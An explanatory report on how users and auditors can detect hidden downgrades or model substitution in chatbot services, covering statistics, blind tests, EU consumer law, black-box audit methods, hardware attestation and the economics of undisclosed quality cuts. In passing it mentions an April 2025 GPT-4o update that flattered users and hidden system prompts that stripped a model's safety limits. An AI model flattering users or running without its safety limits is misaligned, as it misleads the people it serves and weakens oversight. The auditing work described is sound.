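### How many tasks it takes

To find out whether a service has got worse, a user has to count successes on tasks with a clear right answer. The number of tasks needed in each period, before and after the suspected change, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

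where p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, so n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

If the same fall affects only 5% of requests, the average drops from 80% to 79.5%. This difference is 20 times smaller, and because the formula squares the difference, the user needs several hundred times as many tasks to detect it.

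| Success rate before and after | Tasks needed in each period | Time at 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 | 1 day |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 2 weeks |
| 80% and 76% | 1,700 | 12 weeks |
| 80% and 79.5% | 101,000 | 14 years |

One person can thus detect a collapse within a day or two but will never detect a slight fault spread over all requests. Even a real swap of models may cause only a small change. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) examines conversations in which a different model took over for the last turn. On questions about a passage, the largest effects were about 0.04 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the fall in the third row.

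A user is more likely to notice a fault if it is concentrated. A classifier that weakens answers on one subject might lower a user's average success rate by half a point but lower the rate on that subject by ten points. The user could detect the larger drop with 290 tasks on that subject in each period. Anthropic's sticky routing in 2025 also concentrated bad answers.

Asking the same questions in both periods also helps, because the difficulty stays the same. If 15% of the answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, the success rate has fallen by ten percentage points. About 155 questions, each asked once in each period, are enough to detect that drop.

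Users can easily spoil such a count. If a bad afternoon prompted someone to start counting, including that afternoon makes the answers look worse than they usually are. Someone who runs a fresh test every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks.

### Why an unchanged service can seem worse

Chance alone produces what look like real declines in a chatbot's performance. If a chatbot succeeds at 80% of tasks and a person gives it 20 a day, it will fail four on an average day. On about 3% of days, or one day a month, it will fail eight or more.

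The same question can also get different answers from the same model. One cause is the random choice among likely words. Another is that the arithmetic varies slightly with the number of requests a server handles together. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B, set to always choose the most probable word, still gave 80 different answers when sent the same request 1,000 times. A good answer in March and a bad one in April are therefore no evidence of a change.

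People also give a chatbot harder tasks as they learn what it can do, and they stay in the same conversation for longer. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku fell from 72.3 to 47.3. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), people's ratings of a model's replies declined over a conversation, while their ratings of human-written replies rose slightly.

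A user may not be able to tell from the prose that a system's answers have become less accurate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when models worked with a long chat history instead of a fresh start, their accuracy fell while their scores on automatic measures of reply quality rose. The replies became more alike and stayed coherent. A user who notices errors late in a long chat may blame the provider for a problem that a new chat would fix.

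Users' standards also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that votes of "both are bad" for unchanged models on Chatbot Arena became steadily more common. The models there are unnamed, so reputation can't explain the rise. Fourteen pairs of models received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When voters did choose between two answers in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start, so they could still tell better answers from worse.

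A change in who was voting can't explain this rise either. The same voter became harsher towards the same pair of models, by 2.3 percentage points a month, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The rise also persisted when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the subject and difficulty of the questions. Unannounced changes by the companies that ran the models could have contributed, but the rise appeared for models from different makers, including models with published weights. The study doesn't show whether voters wanted more or had become better at spotting flaws. Chen and colleagues also didn't have the text of the questions, which may have become harder in ways that the study's categories missed.

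Seventeen of the 18 models with the most votes would have appeared to be getting worse if a platform had tracked each one alone. Chen and colleagues cut this false decline from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 by subtracting the change that other unchanged models showed in the same month. A user can do something similar by putting the same questions to a model that can't have changed, such as one stored on their own computer. If both models now seem worse, the user's standards have probably changed.

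Expectations can affect how people judge an answer, even within a single sitting. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people compared passages that a person or a model had rephrased. The score for the model's versions rose from 51% to 68% when they were labeled "Human Generated". A user who has just seen a headline about a chatbot's decline may likewise judge its next answer more harshly.

### Blind comparisons of models

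A blind test removes the effect of expectation. Many users called GPT-5 a step back when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, had 490 people hold 850 conversations with both models without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with no preference in the rest. Chance could produce a five-point gap in a sample of that size, though Surge AI calls it a "clear preference". The conversations covered personal advice, venting and small talk, so the test didn't compare the models on mathematics or code. Surge AI also used the models through the API, so it didn't test ChatGPT's faulty router. VentureBeat describes a public website that offered a similar blind test, with divided results, but those came from people who chose to post them.

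A user can clearly prefer the less capable of two models. The human judges in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) tended to prefer GPT-3.5's conversation to GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o is a later model that scores higher on most tests. A closer look at 60 replies suggested that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging.

In these experiments, people saw two answers side by side and chose the one they preferred. A user who suspects a silent change has a harder task, because the old answer exists only in memory or in a saved chat and usually responds to a different question. If blind judges split almost evenly between two models as different as GPT-4o and GPT-5, a user's feeling that last month's version was better is weak evidence unless something else supports it.

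### What many complaints can show

Pooling users' reports overcomes the limits of a small sample. Suppose 100,000 people each give a service 20 tasks a day, and each task has an 80% chance of success. On an ordinary day, about 3,200 people will have eight or more failures. If a fault halves the chance of success for 2,000 people, nearly all of them will have at least eight failures, raising the total to about 5,100. The total normally varies by only about a hundred, so anyone who could see everyone's results would detect the fault within a day. Individual users still couldn't tell whether the fault had affected them, because six in ten of those with eight or more failures would have had that many anyway.

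But a forum shows the number of posts, not the number of failures. If 1% of people with a bad day post about it, the fault raises the number of posts from 32 to 51. If there is no fault, but a news story about the service's decline leads 2% of them to post, the number rises from 32 to 64. An imaginary fault can therefore produce more posts than a real one. Collecting more posts doesn't correct this, because averaging over many people removes chance variation but not a bias they share, such as rising expectations or having read the same headline.

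The details in the posts are more useful than their number. When users who couldn't have copied one another report the same odd symptom, or trouble that began at the same hour, mood is an unlikely explanation. Examples include the foreign characters in Claude's replies in 2025 and the identical entries that ChatGPT subscribers found in their logs in 2026. Posts that describe a model only as lazier or less intelligent fit a real fault and a false alarm equally well. But a provider that dismisses them all will miss some real faults, as the complaints about Claude Code showed.

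### The notice that consumer law requires

A consumer in the European Union may have a legal right to be told about some of these changes. Under Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), a company that supplies a digital service over a period of time may change it beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The company must also make the change at no extra cost to the consumer and inform them of it "in a clear and comprehensible manner".

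Stricter rules apply when a change does more than minor harm to a consumer's access to the service or use of it. The company must explain the change and its timing reasonably in advance, on a durable medium, and tell consumers that they can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. Consumers don't have this right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The European Union defines a durable medium as one that lets a person store information addressed personally to them and reproduce it unchanged. An email would normally qualify, but release notes on a public web page probably would not, because they aren't addressed to a particular person and the company can edit them.

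It is unclear whether a court or regulator has applied Article 19 to a chatbot, and several of its terms could be disputed. A company could argue that a 3% drop on one test is minor. A lower default effort setting looks like a modification, but an accidental bug fits better under the separate rules on whether a service matches its contract. If a provider gives a subscriber a weaker model because of "account activity", the outcome may depend on whether the contract allows this and gives a valid reason. The article protects consumers, so a business that builds its product on an API has to rely on its own contract.

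The law requires providers to tell consumers about changes they might not notice, but if a provider breaks it by sending no notice, the consumer has to discover the change before complaining. On a plain reading, the 30 days don't run out for someone who never received the notice, which helps a consumer who learns of the change months later.

### Checking a suspected change

The evidence supports the following procedure for a user who thinks a service has got worse.

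1. Save the question, the answer, the time, the model's name on the screen, the settings and any notice. If the service lets users export their data, look there for the name of the model that answered.
2. Rule out the ordinary causes. Check the usage limit, the effort setting, any warnings about the account and the provider's release notes. Then ask the same question about ten times in new chats, with memory switched off. If most of the answers are good, the cause was probably chance or a long conversation.
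3. Don't ask the model whether it is a cheaper version or has been holding back. Ask 40 one-word questions several times each, and compare the answers with an earlier record or with the named model's answers through its API. A large difference points to another model or to new instructions.
4. Run a fixed set of tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong, and compare the score with one from before the suspected change. Twenty tasks will reveal only a collapse, and a fall of ten points takes 150 or more. If the suspicion concerns one subject, use only tasks on that subject.
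5. If the work has no right answer, ask someone to mix old and new answers to the same questions and remove the dates before judging them. Put the questions to an unchanged model as well, to see whether standards have moved.
6. Report the result to the provider and to other users with exact times and log entries, and look for people who found the same details before they read about them.
7. Without a record from before, start one now. Until it is long enough to be useful, check important answers against another source, whatever the label on them.

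## Tests from outside and proofs from the provider

An outside auditor can send a service hundreds of chosen prompts and compare the answers with those of an unaltered copy of the model, which a single user rarely manages to do. Such a test often costs less than a dollar and can reveal that a service runs a different model from the one it advertises. It works much less well when the change is small, rare or aimed at particular people. If only the company under test holds the model, an auditor can at best notice that something has changed. Providers could fill part of this gap by proving which model produced an answer, though the strongest kind of proof is still far too slow for ordinary use.

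### How a black-box audit works

A black-box test uses only the requests sent to a service and the answers that come back. Most such audits follow the same steps.

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects answers to them from a trusted copy of the model, for example one downloaded from its maker.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service with the same settings, often several times each, because a model's answers vary.
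3. A formula reduces the difference between the two sets of answers to a single number.
4. The auditor works out how large that number could get by chance if both sets came from the same model, and picks a threshold that chance would exceed only 5% of the time, say. This 5% is the false-alarm rate.
5. If the number exceeds the threshold, the auditor flags the service.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing*. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two from the service, but one from each agree at only 9. The difference is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets of answers came from the same model, it would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the 6, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into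 two random piles, recalculate the difference, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles produce a 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In simulations, the researchers used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia as prompts and collected ten continuations of each. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written) 77.4% of the time in the median case. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three in four swaps between some closely related ones, such as the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. This weakness matters because a small model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money.

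The researchers then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, offered by nine companies in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Each audit cost at most 93 cents, even on the most expensive service. Perplexity's versions failed every test. In one example, which used a passage about a book of interviews as the prompt, Meta's own weights gave varied publication details, but all three Perplexity answers printed in the paper named the same publisher and the year 1988. Someone who asked only once would have seen nothing odd. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The results show what such an audit can find, but they are no guide to whom to trust now because the companies have had two years to change their services.

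A flagged service isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the measured difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. The test can therefore show a customer that the delivered model differs from the advertised one, but the customer still has to check whether some answers are correct to learn whether the difference does any harm.

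### Ranking one answer against a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor compares that answer with 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model on their own computer. For every token in an answer, the trusted copy lists the possible tokens in order of probability, and the auditor records the actual token's position in the list. The answer's score is the average of the logarithms of these positions. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the trusted answers by score. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over 100 prompts. Bunching at one end is a sign of a different model.

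The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, so the test examines the kind of text people request. The test also detected hidden system prompts that removed a model's safety limits, even when the service used them for only part of its traffic.

Quantization was harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a quantized model from none to all and averaged the detection rate over that range. For models stored at 4 bits per weight, their test scored 0.64 with Llama, 0.59 with Mistral and 0.39 with Gemma. At 8 bits, it scored 0.05 with both Gemma and Mistral. The test allowed 5% false alarms, so it would score the same on an unchanged model. The test by Gao and colleagues did little better on these two, and a third method did worse. With the 8-bit Llama, the best score was only 0.16.

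These failures depend partly on the amount of evidence. Gao and colleagues reported good detection of 8-bit models in their own simulations, using 250 answers of up to 50 tokens. Zhu and colleagues limited every method to 100 answers of up to 30 tokens from the service and used a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less varied. A larger audit might have caught more. 8-bit storage also probably changes most answers very little, which would make it hard to detect and, outside long tasks, fairly harmless.

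A test can react to a formatting difference instead of a change in the model. In trials on live services, Gao and colleagues' method flagged a version of Mistral hosted by Hugging Face every time, while the rank test seldom did. Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the method's detection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

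### Substitutes that answer only some requests

A provider could replace a model for only one request in ten. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces a test called IRIS for such cases. The auditor asks for random digits or short random strings, because models differ in which ones they tend to produce. A program trained on answers from the genuine model and from likely substitutes then scores each reply. The auditor needs only the returned text and a trusted service from which to collect the genuine model's answers in advance, without access to the model's weights.

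The researchers call a reply a "tell" if it is very untypical of the advertised model. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the share of the substitute's replies that are tells. A single query then exposes the substitution with probability εq. The chance that m independent queries all fail to do so is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). If the auditor will accept a chance δ of missing the substitution, the number of queries needed is

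m* = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

rounded up to a whole number. Take a substitute that answers 10% of requests and gives itself away in 42% of its replies, an illustrative figure. For a 5% chance of missing it, m* = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 3.00 / 0.042, or 72 queries. If the substitute answered every request, 8 queries would be enough, and if it answered 1% of them, the auditor would need 714.

The formula assumes that the genuine model almost never produces a tell. With 72 queries and a 5% limit on false alarms, at most about one genuine reply in 1,440 may be a tell. To be reasonably sure of that, the auditor would have to collect about 4,300 replies from the trusted service without seeing a tell. The auditor therefore needs this much larger collection before testing a suspect service with so few queries, but can reuse it for every service that offers the same model.

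As substitution becomes rarer, the number of queries needed to detect it also rises much faster if the two models are hard to tell apart. If the substitute's answers are easy to recognize, an auditor needs ten times as many queries to detect a substitute used in 1% of requests as one used in 10%. If they aren't, the auditor has to rely on a slight shift in the average score and needs 100 times as many.

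Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 17 commercial models by mixing real answers from one model into another's. When a substitute model answered 30% of 80 queries, they detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases with no substitution. That average covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs. The researchers excluded the other 54 as too hard to distinguish, and many of those paired closely related models, such as two from the Qwen3 or GPT-4 family.

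Even a false-alarm rate of 1.7% can make a substantial share of accusations false if cheating is rare. Suppose one service in 20 replaces 30% of its answers and the test performs as it did in this experiment. Among 1,000 services, the test would correctly flag about 43 and wrongly flag about 16, so roughly one accusation in four would be false. An auditor should repeat the test on fresh answers before publicly naming a service.

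IRIS deliberately excludes some changes that users care about, including differences in reasoning effort, because a service that charges by the token gains nothing from reducing effort. A service that charges a flat subscription does gain, and the test would not have covered the lower default effort in Claude Code.

### Honest services that do not match

When Zhang and colleagues compared companies that host the same published model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. An auditor who flags every difference will therefore accuse almost every host. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Hosts choose their own temperature, add default system prompts or discourage the model from repeating itself, and they seldom document these choices.

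Their test first measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, since a legitimate change in temperature tends to shift all the answers together. Finally, it counts the answers that still look very unusual. If a substitute model writes a tenth of the answers, a few should look unusual at any temperature. The researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and set the threshold at the highest count of unusual answers any of them produced.

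The researchers tested 26 apparently honest services that host Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests per audit, the test's false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any service. They then simulated a provider that replaced 10% of the answers, using several substitutes and both short and long replies. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and needed two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

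The test did worst when the substitute was the release just before the advertised one. When Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B in long replies, the test caught the substitution at most 7% of the time. That was true even with the older model writing a quarter of the answers and the auditor sending 400 requests. This weakness matters because a provider could plausibly substitute an old release that it already runs.

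Mei and colleagues also adapted the tests by Gao and Zhu to the same broad range of honest settings, and neither ever detected the main substitutes at 10%. The comparison puts the older tests at a disadvantage, because they check only whether a service matches one particular copy, and their thresholds had to be raised a long way so that every acceptable configuration would pass. *API-TAIL* is also a company's own preprint and compares the company's method with rivals that the company adapted, so an independent replication would help.

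The test's results depend a good deal on which settings count as "acceptable". When the researchers removed repetition penalties from their list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. Their list also included versions of the model stored at lower precision, and services that used 4-bit weights passed almost every audit with short answers. That result would not help a customer who considers 4-bit storage a breach of what they paid for. An auditor can use statistics to measure how surprising an answer is, but someone still has to decide which differences a provider may leave undisclosed.

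### What outside tests miss

The tests differ in what they compare, but each needs some source of answers that the auditor already trusts.

| Test | What the auditor compares | What the auditor must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Matching positions in two sets of answers | Answers from a trusted copy |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The rank of each answer among 100 trusted ones | The model's weights |
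| IRIS | Random digits and strings | Answers from a trusted service and from likely substitutes |
| API-TAIL | The number of answers the advertised model would rarely write | The model's weights |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, so the second and fourth tests can't examine those models. An auditor can still check a reseller by treating the official service as the trusted source. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes this approach with 16 models, including several from the Claude and GPT families. But nobody outside these companies has a second copy to check the official services against. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's answers with its earlier ones. This can show that the service has changed since March, for example, but not whether the March version was the model the company described. It also requires someone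 to have saved enough answers in March.

Passing an outside test proves less than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three shadow APIs and found differences from the official models, but cautions that a pass "should not be interpreted as certifying faithful serving". The test covers only the prompts in the sample, so it can easily miss changes aimed at one subject. If a filter affects one request in 1,000, an audit of 100 ordinary prompts has less than a 10% chance of including an affected request, and a single strange answer among 100 would rarely raise an alarm. To find such a filter, the auditor has to suspect the subject first and write prompts about it.

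Outside tests reveal changes to a model's weights more easily than they reveal filters. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on programming examples and could detect the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia passages unrelated to programming. The training had slightly altered its writing on other subjects too. A classifier or router that acts only on certain requests leaves all other answers unchanged, so tests on other subjects will miss it.

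Even a well-chosen set of prompts can miss changes aimed at particular users. An auditor whose account looks normal would not detect the restrictions that OpenAI places on accounts it finds suspicious. Audits through an API also miss faults in the app, such as those in Claude Code in 2026. A provider that recognised an auditor's requests could give them better answers than other users receive, so passing an audit is the weakest evidence for the providers most likely to cheat.

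Sometimes the provider doesn't believe it has changed the model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a model's name refers to a whole system, including its prompts, filters, software and hardware as well as its weights. The provider can change any of these and keep the name. Users in different regions or with different types of account may also receive different versions at the same time. A research group that fails to reproduce a published result then can't tell whether the result was wrong, the method differed or the system had changed.

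OpenAI's API has supplied a code, called the system fingerprint, with some of its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in the spring of 2026, using the same prompt and settings throughout. Customers choose dated versions of a model so that it will stay the same, but even the steadiest dated version of GPT-4o returned 37 different codes. The most common one accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. GPT-4.1 returned 223 codes. A customer therefore can't use the code to confirm that a system is still the one someone tested last month. Nor do the codes show whether the answers got better or worse, because OpenAI has not explained exactly what makes a code change, and some differences may only reflect which machine handled the request. OpenAI has since marked the feature as outdated and left it out of its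 newer API.

### Signed reports from the hardware

According to Zhang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues treat the difficulty of detecting rare substitution from outside as a reason to fall back on trusted hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot secretly alter. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and the model's weights, a short code that changes if either of them changes. It then signs a report containing the hash. This signed report, called an attestation, also covers the key the program uses to sign each answer. Anyone with the report can check that a particular answer came from the program and weights it describes, without seeing the weights.

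With signed answers, the subscribers who reported downgrades from GPT-5.6 Pro could have checked which model had replied. The check also works for closed models, and it protects a person whose account the provider has singled out, because the evidence is included in that person's own answers.

The provider has to cooperate, however, and the report covers only what the provider puts inside the sealed area. If the model runs there but the system prompt and the output filter don't, the provider can still change answers by altering the model's input or output. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so a report on the weights alone wouldn't reveal it either. The report would expose these changes only if the sealed area included every part of the service that can affect an answer.

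Ristea and Mavroudis note that attestation does not protect users from a provider that controls the whole attestation system, including the keys. They name cost as the main obstacle. The provider needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a way to manage the keys, which they say does not yet exist for AI systems at commercial scale. They give no figure for how much attestation would slow a service or raise its price.

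A hash is also meaningless to most people until someone connects it to a known version of the service. A provider could publish each hash in a public log, as issuers of website certificates do, so users in different countries could check whether they were getting the same system.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

It takes less computation to repeat some of the provider's calculations and check whether the results match. Chips differ in how they round numbers, so the repetition isn't exact. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that allows for these differences.

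The software that picks each token generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they should make nearly the same choices. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and calculates which token the model should have picked at each position. In the experiments, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Where they don't match, the checker measures how far the provider's token scored below the expected one. A small gap suggests harmless rounding, while a large gap suggests a different model or a fault.

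The researchers tested this on three open models, the largest with 30 billion weights. The method could distinguish a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, about a long paragraph. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With a shared seed, there is usually only one correct token. The outside tests above can only check whether an answer is plausible for the advertised model, so they would need far more text to do the same job, if they could do it at all.

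Differences in hardware weaken the method. When the researchers accepted several types of chip and setup as honest, the standard version of the test could no longer detect two small changes in the 30-billion-weight model: a slightly higher temperature, and a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely candidates for one token in 100. Both became detectable when the checker used the same setup as the provider. A different way of combining the scores also helped.

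Recomputing an answer takes less computing than writing it did, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can produce one. If a provider checked one answer in 100, its computing would rise by about 0.2% to 0.3%. Rarer faults take more checks to find. In August 2025, Anthropic at first misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a fault affected that share of answers, a checker would need about 375 random answers for a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. A large service produces that many in moments. The check could still miss the bad answer if the fault had changed the calculation only slightly.

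Karvonen and colleagues also describe a faster variant in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations with each answer. Two tokens were then enough to detect 4-bit quantization. A provider that used a cheaper model would also have to run the right one to produce a valid record, which would cancel the saving. But the record shows only that the right model could have processed the text, not that it generated it. This variant would probably have missed the 2025 error that made some of Anthropic's software drop the likeliest token, because that error came after the model had calculated its probabilities. The version with the shared seed also checks how tokens are selected from those probabilities.

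Both versions require a trusted copy of the weights. For an open model, anyone with the right computer can check a service today, even without a shared seed, by setting the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. For a closed model, only the provider or an auditor it gives access to can run the check. A company could still use the method to look for its own bugs, such as those that Anthropic's benchmarks missed in 2025, but customers would have to trust the company's report of the result.

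The checker also has to know what the provider intended to run, which Karvonen and colleagues call the specification. It includes the weights, the numerical precision and the settings for choosing words. If the specification allows 8-bit storage, an 8-bit model passes. If it includes a system prompt that favours the provider's own products, the check confirms that the service used that prompt.

### Mathematical proofs

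A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to trust either a chip or an auditor. The provider produces mathematical evidence that it ran a particular model on a particular input, and anyone can verify this evidence without learning the weights. Verification doesn't require a statistical threshold or a copy of the model.

Proofs of this kind take too long to be used for chatbots at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove each token from LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove. Another system needs about 44 minutes per token for a model roughly half that size. The methods have improved a great deal since 2022, when, according to work mentioned by Gao and colleagues, a single prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes to prove. But the leading chatbots are far larger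 than the models in these experiments.

A provider could use such proofs more sparingly, for instance only for disputed answers. But at these speeds, proving even one short answer from a small model would take hours or days.

### What a proof of identity leaves open

All these proofs concern which system produced an answer, not how the provider trained its weights. A service running DeepSeek-R1's published weights could supply a valid attestation and still produce the kind of insecure code that CrowdStrike found.

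If OpenAI had been signing its answers when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the hash would have changed with the new weights, and users who checked it would have known about the update without an announcement. But they would not have learned from the hash that the new version flattered people, which OpenAI's own tests had missed.

A hash is more useful when someone has tested the system it identifies. If an independent laboratory measured how often a chatbot gave wrong medical advice and published the hash of that version, a patient's software could check whether the same version was answering now. If it was, the patient would know that the measured error rate applied to it, but not whether this particular answer was one of the errors. Ristea and Mavroudis similarly argue that safety audits lose their value if nobody can tell whether the audited system is still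 the one in use.

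## How hidden changes turn into general distrust

Most users have neither a signed report nor test results for the version that answers them, so their trust in an answer depends partly on their trust in the whole service. Discovering one hidden change can make them trust the service less and discount its sound answers along with the bad ones. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mainly using the examples of used cars, doctors and mechanics, and have shown that such distrust can be reasonable. It is much less clear that AI users have reacted this way.

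### Paying for the average

Suppose a full AI service is worth $20 a month to a user and costs the provider $14 to run, while a degraded version is worth $8 and costs $5. If users could tell the two apart, both could sell at a profit. If they can't, they will pay at most the average value. When a share q of the services on the market are full ones, that average is

20q + 8(1 − q) = 8 + 12q

A provider of the full service covers its costs only if 8 + 12q is at least 14, so q has to be at least one half. The table assumes that providers charge the most that users will pay.

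| Share of full services | Price | Profit on a full service | Profit on a degraded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $17.60 | $3.60 | $12.60 |
| 60% | $15.20 | $1.20 | $10.20 |
| 50% | $14.00 | $0 | $9.00 |
| 40% | $12.80 | −$1.20 | $7.80 |
| 0% | $8.00 | none on sale | $3.00 |

Below one half, honest providers lose money on every user and leave. Only degraded services remain, and each sale produces a benefit of $3 (the user's $8 minus the $5 cost) instead of the $6 a full service would have produced.

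A market that starts well above one half can still decline. A provider that degrades its service saves $9 a month on each user. If it is one of 100 equal providers, the average value drops by only 12 cents, so it keeps $8.88 of the saving, while the other 99 also lose 12 cents per user. Akerlof (1970) identified this incentive in *The Market for "Lemons"*. When buyers judge a product by the market average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers.

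In Akerlof's example, the market disappears. Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners of cars worth less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. At $600, the average car on offer is worth $450 to a buyer, and at every other price it is also worth less to a buyer than the price. No cars are sold, although every one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it destroys as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

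The owner of a bad used car cannot easily change its quality, but an AI provider chooses the quality of its service and can change it overnight. Economists call this moral hazard, which means one party can act at the other's expense without the other seeing it.

Subscriptions also have a fixed price, so suspicious users can't offer to pay less. At $16 a month, a user in the example should stay if at least two thirds of services are full ones, and cancel otherwise. A user who pays nothing has no reason to leave even if the service is certainly degraded, since it is still worth $8.

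Having only a few large providers should help. If there were three and users judged them as a group, one that degraded its service would lower the average by $4 and keep only $5 of its $9 saving. Users also know the providers by name, so most of the damage should fall on the one that cheated. Unofficial resellers are closer to Akerlof's used-car dealers, because there are many of them and a disgraced one can reopen under another name.

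### What a seller can get away with

The buyer of a bad car usually finds out after driving it for a while, but users cannot judge many of a chatbot's answers even after relying on them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such products credence goods, a category they added to Nelson's search and experience goods. After a repair, for example, a driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part.

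*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways to cheat the buyer of a credence good. Undertreatment means providing a cheap service that doesn't solve the problem. Overtreatment means providing an expensive service when a cheap one would have solved it. Overcharging means providing the cheap service and billing for the expensive one. An AI provider would undertreat a user by sending a hard question to a small model, and overtreat one by running long, billable reasoning on an easy question. It would overcharge by answering an easy question with a small model and billing for a large model.

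Two protections determine what a seller can get away with. Verifiability means buyers can check which service they received, though not whether it was the one they needed. Liability means the seller must provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem.

| Protection | Cheating that remains possible |
|---|---|
| Neither | Undertreatment, overtreatment, overcharging |
| Verifiability only | Undertreatment, overtreatment |
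| Liability only | Overtreatment, overcharging |
| Both | Overtreatment |

With liability alone, a dishonest seller will normally overcharge rather than overtreat, because billing for extra work brings in the same money as doing it, without the cost. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the common advice to ask a mechanic for the old part, which helps the driver verify that it was replaced. Attestation would give a chatbot's user a similar check. It could prove that a small model had answered, but the user would still not know whether the question needed a larger one.

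A provider that charges by the token can overcharge users even when they receive exactly the answer they should have, as Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, but the provider could report four and double the charge for it. The text would be identical, so the user could not prove the fraud or even notice it. If the provider also had to publish the probabilities behind each token, an inflated count would be harder to pass off as genuine, but the researchers still found a profitable way to do it. They propose charging by the character, which users can count for themselves. Their work doesn't show that any provider has overcharged in this way.

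Human experts seem to exploit their customers' ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite an American survey that estimated more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Neither market has collapsed, which is one reason to doubt that hidden cheating must drive buyers away.

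### A market in the laboratory

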